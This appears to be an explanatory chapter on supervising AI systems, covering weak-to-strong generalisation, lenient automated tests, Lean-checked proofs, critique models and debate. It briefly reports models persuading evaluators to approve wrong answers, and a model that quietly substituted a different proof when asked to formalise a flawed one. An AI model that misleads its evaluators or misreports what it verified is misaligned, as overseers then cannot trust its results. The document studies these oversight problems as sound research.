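The students had no correct labels for these tasks, yet they nearly always outperformed their teachers. Burns and colleagues attribute this to what the large model learned in pre-training. If it can already distinguish valid inferences from invalid ones, the weak labels only have to indicate which of its existing concepts the developer wants. That takes far fewer bits than teaching the concept. Identifying one rule among 1,024 takes 10 bits, but if pre-training has ruled out all but four, 2 bits are enough.

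The results are weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. The "correct" labels for this task were people's comparisons, so even full recovery would show only that the student had learned to match human preferences, not that it had overcome a blind spot people share.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their test may be easier than the problem it models. First, the pre-training text contains much human-level work on the same tasks, so the student had in effect already been trained on good answers. A future system might have no such examples for tasks beyond human ability. Second, a large model has probably learned much more about how people judge things than about how a small model errs, so it could copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's.

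### When the student copies the errors

The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. With ordinary fine-tuning, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the teacher's errors in at least 10% of cases. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

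The student copied its teacher more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language benchmarks and about 5 more on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

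This matters because the error floor concerns unlimited feedback. The earlier learner, for example, must choose between the completeness rule and the warmth rule, and annotators' clicks match the warmth rule 75% of the time and the completeness rule 70%. Suppose the rules disagree on a tenth of cases, and pre-training has given the learner odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of completeness. If the learner assumes that clicks are right 75% of the time and err independently, each click shifts its log odds towards warmth by 0.055 on average, enough to cancel the initial odds after about 126 clicks. (This calculation does not come from a published source.) Prior knowledge protects such a learner only if the learner stops early or allows for the possibility that annotators share a bias.

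*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that the gap between the expected errors of a student model and its teacher depends on how much the two disagree. The student is more likely to improve on its teacher when it approximates the average of the teachers that training could have produced, instead of the particular teacher it learned from.

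For squared error, this amounts to removing the teacher's random variation. Suppose the correct score for an answer is 3.4, and three equally likely teachers would score it 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6. Their average squared error is 0.40. A student that predicts their average, 3.0, has a squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.24, is the average squared disagreement between the student and the teachers. The remaining 0.16 comes from the error in the teachers' average, which a student that matches the average will keep. In theory, then, the distinction between random and systematic error applies to model teachers just as it does to human ones.

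A student needs something else to correct systematic errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories gave the student: more capacity than the teacher, stronger penalties on complexity, or training that stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) combines early stopping with a teacher that errs only because it is too small, and derives formulas for both models' errors. The active-bottleneck paper studies a student with none of these advantages. In its linear model, a student that sees m labelled inputs can adjust its parameters in only m directions. If the teacher's solution doesn't fit within those directions, the student can't reproduce it exactly and may leave out some of the teacher's errors.

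The amount of training can change the outcome. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple image network that teaches a more flexible one. With abundant data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but too much training can undo the gain. With scarce data, the student memorises its examples, which can do little or great harm depending on the number of examples.

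*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that rely on a misleading feature, as annotators do when they reward warmth. Given enough labels from the teacher, the student handles this feature better than the teacher does if the cases where it misleads are equally common in both models' training data. The gain is larger when the two models' internal representations are less alike. This is discouraging for human feedback on taste or tone, because a language model learned about them from text by people much like the annotators.

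Researchers can also filter out labels that conflict with the student's own answers. In one experiment in *SwS* (2025), a model trained for mathematical reasoning learned from a teacher that was generally weaker but better in a few areas. The researchers removed problems on which the two kept disagreeing and kept those where the teacher seemed reliable and the student struggled, and the student improved further. But persistent disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and this kind of filter keeps any error that both models make.

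Pre-training therefore adds information about the target when the answer is a fact the model has learned elsewhere, such as how notice clauses usually work. It adds less when the answer depends on what a particular developer or tenant wants. Relying on the model in that case means trusting that its training text reflects those wishes better than the feedback does.

### What automatic checks establish

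A program that checks answers doesn't get tired, and friendly prose doesn't influence it. What it establishes depends on the kind of check:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Exact answer | The final answer matches the key | Whether the key is right and the reasoning sound |
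| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |

Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the answer key used an average of 34 tests per problem. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 34 random tests 71% of the time, and 300 random tests 5% of the time. In practice, programs tend to fail on unusual inputs, and programmers who overlooked such an input when writing the code will probably overlook it when writing the tests.

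In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, about eightyfold. Models' pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model was allowed, because the original tests had accepted programs that didn't work. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks, also found overly lenient tests.

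Lenient tests do the most harm on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If a model solves half of a set of easy problems, 95% of the programs that pass will be correct. If it solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, only 17% of the programs that pass will be correct. A developer who lets the model keep trying until something passes, or trains it on whatever passes, will mostly select wrong programs on the hard problem.

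The experiments with noisy rewards suggested that random errors in a checker often only slow learning. But a checker that lacks a needed test accepts the same faulty program every time, and training makes the model more likely to write that program.

Many valuable tasks have no short answer to check against an answer key. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems that required complete arguments in specialised areas of mathematics, and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several proposed solutions that had at first looked credible. Formal proof avoids this difficulty because a computer can check every step.

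### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. This is the largest test so far of whether machine checking can keep up with machine-written research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that the company says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

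Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a machine-checked proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors. By contrast, the ten results it had released in August from another model all came with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

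The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure isn't an estimate of the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read hundreds of papers in a day, and the revisions ranged from faulty proofs to an outdated citation.

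Experts are cautious about the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae reports. When International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared, mathematicians had not confirmed several prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

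OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group did not endorse the proofs. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Readers could better judge how much to trust the unchecked proofs if they knew how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for those problems.

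### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A valid Lean proof may not confirm the argument in the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the proof the user wanted to check is still wrong.

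Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper's proof needs the same peer review as any other, because the Lean code doesn't verify it, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

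According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the formal check has served its main purpose of establishing the theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper can't rely on the check.

People still have to check that the theorem's formal statement is the right one. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), outsiders in the Navier–Stokes case needed to compile the code on a clean system, check which axioms and imported files it uses, and confirm that it states the problem as the prize rules do. As of 20 September, the essay's author had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had done all this.

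This is still a large gain in information. A human referee can miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but Lean rejects the step, so the referee can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. A mistake in either of those would recur every time the proof ran. Suppose a programmer proves that a lease tool always returns the notice period in clause 3. The proof may be correct, but a later clause changes the notice period for tenants who leave in winter, and only someone who knows this can see that the specification is wrong.

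Formal checking also can't establish whether a result is new or worth having, as Techno-Science notes. A formal proof meets Rodriguez Dominguez's condition for the floor to vanish if the target is "a true theorem", but much of the information missing for "a useful contribution to mathematics" still has to come from mathematicians.

### Critiques and smaller tasks

Where no program can check the answer, developers can try to make the human judge more accurate. Burns and colleagues describe two common approaches, in which a model criticises another model's output or breaks a hard problem into simpler ones. Both rely on some feature of the problem that makes an answer easier to check than to find. An annotator may miss the winter clause in a long lease, but if a model points to it, he can read it in a few seconds. The information comes from the lease, and the model only directs his attention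 to it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a later experiment with computer code. Reviewers preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. But it reported some bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

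False criticisms can cancel the benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Without help, an evaluator catches 8 of them and wrongly rejects 4 good answers, so he is right 84% of the time. With a critic, he catches 16 but believes enough false criticisms to reject 12 good answers. He is still right 84% of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake costs more, and a study that counted only the errors he caught would report that his performance had doubled. (The figures are illustrative.)

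Breaking a task into parts makes each part easier to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries. Labellers could judge each step without reading the whole book. The finished summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

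This approach has two weaknesses. First, small errors accumulate. A checker who is right about each section of a lease 98% of the time gets all 20 sections right only 67% of the time. Second, parts of a document can depend on one another. Someone who sees only the clause that sets two months' notice can't know that another clause extends it. More checkers would reduce the first kind of error if their mistakes were independent, but not the second, because none of them has seen both clauses.

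### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Supporters of this method hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can point out the flaw. Results with human judges are mixed and depend heavily on what the judges can see.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read an argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, followed by a counter-argument to each. They answered about as accurately as people who saw no arguments.

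Two later experiments had better results. In both, the debaters could read a long passage, while the judge could see only the parts they quoted.

| Experiment | Debaters | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) | People | One adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time | 74% | 84% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) | Language models | No passage and no arguments | 60% | 88% |

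The gains of 10 and 28 percentage points are measured against different baselines. The 60% baseline comes from people who answered questions about a text they hadn't seen, so any accurate quotation would have helped them. The 74% baseline is stricter because a single adviser could also quote the passage. The improvement over 74% suggests that an opponent adds something beyond access to the text, since a lone adviser can leave out evidence against their own answer.

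In the 2024 experiment, Khan, Hughes and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without further training. A debater wrote several arguments and used the one a preference model rated most persuasive, or revised its argument after a critique. Judges then chose the correct answer more often. By contrast, Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win approval and found that evaluators approved more wrong answers. The two experiments differed in more than the number of models, so they don't isolate the effect of having an opponent. Still, they suggest that a developer whose model is good at persuading people should have another model argue against it.

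Part of the debate's success came from software that marked whether each quotation appeared in the passage, so a debater couldn't invent evidence without the judge noticing. Few real disputes about an answer have such a simple test. If the question is whether advice is tactful or a business plan is sensible, the judge has only the two arguments to go on and may favour the more fluent one.

Debate also can't reveal what neither side mentions. If both debaters come from the same language model and that model misses the winter clause, the judge will hear two arguments about tone. A debater that detects the clause will raise it only if doing so supports its assigned answer. Developers can test for this by planting errors and measuring how often judges find them, with and without help. The planted errors need to resemble those the models make, including ones the developers would probably miss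 themselves.
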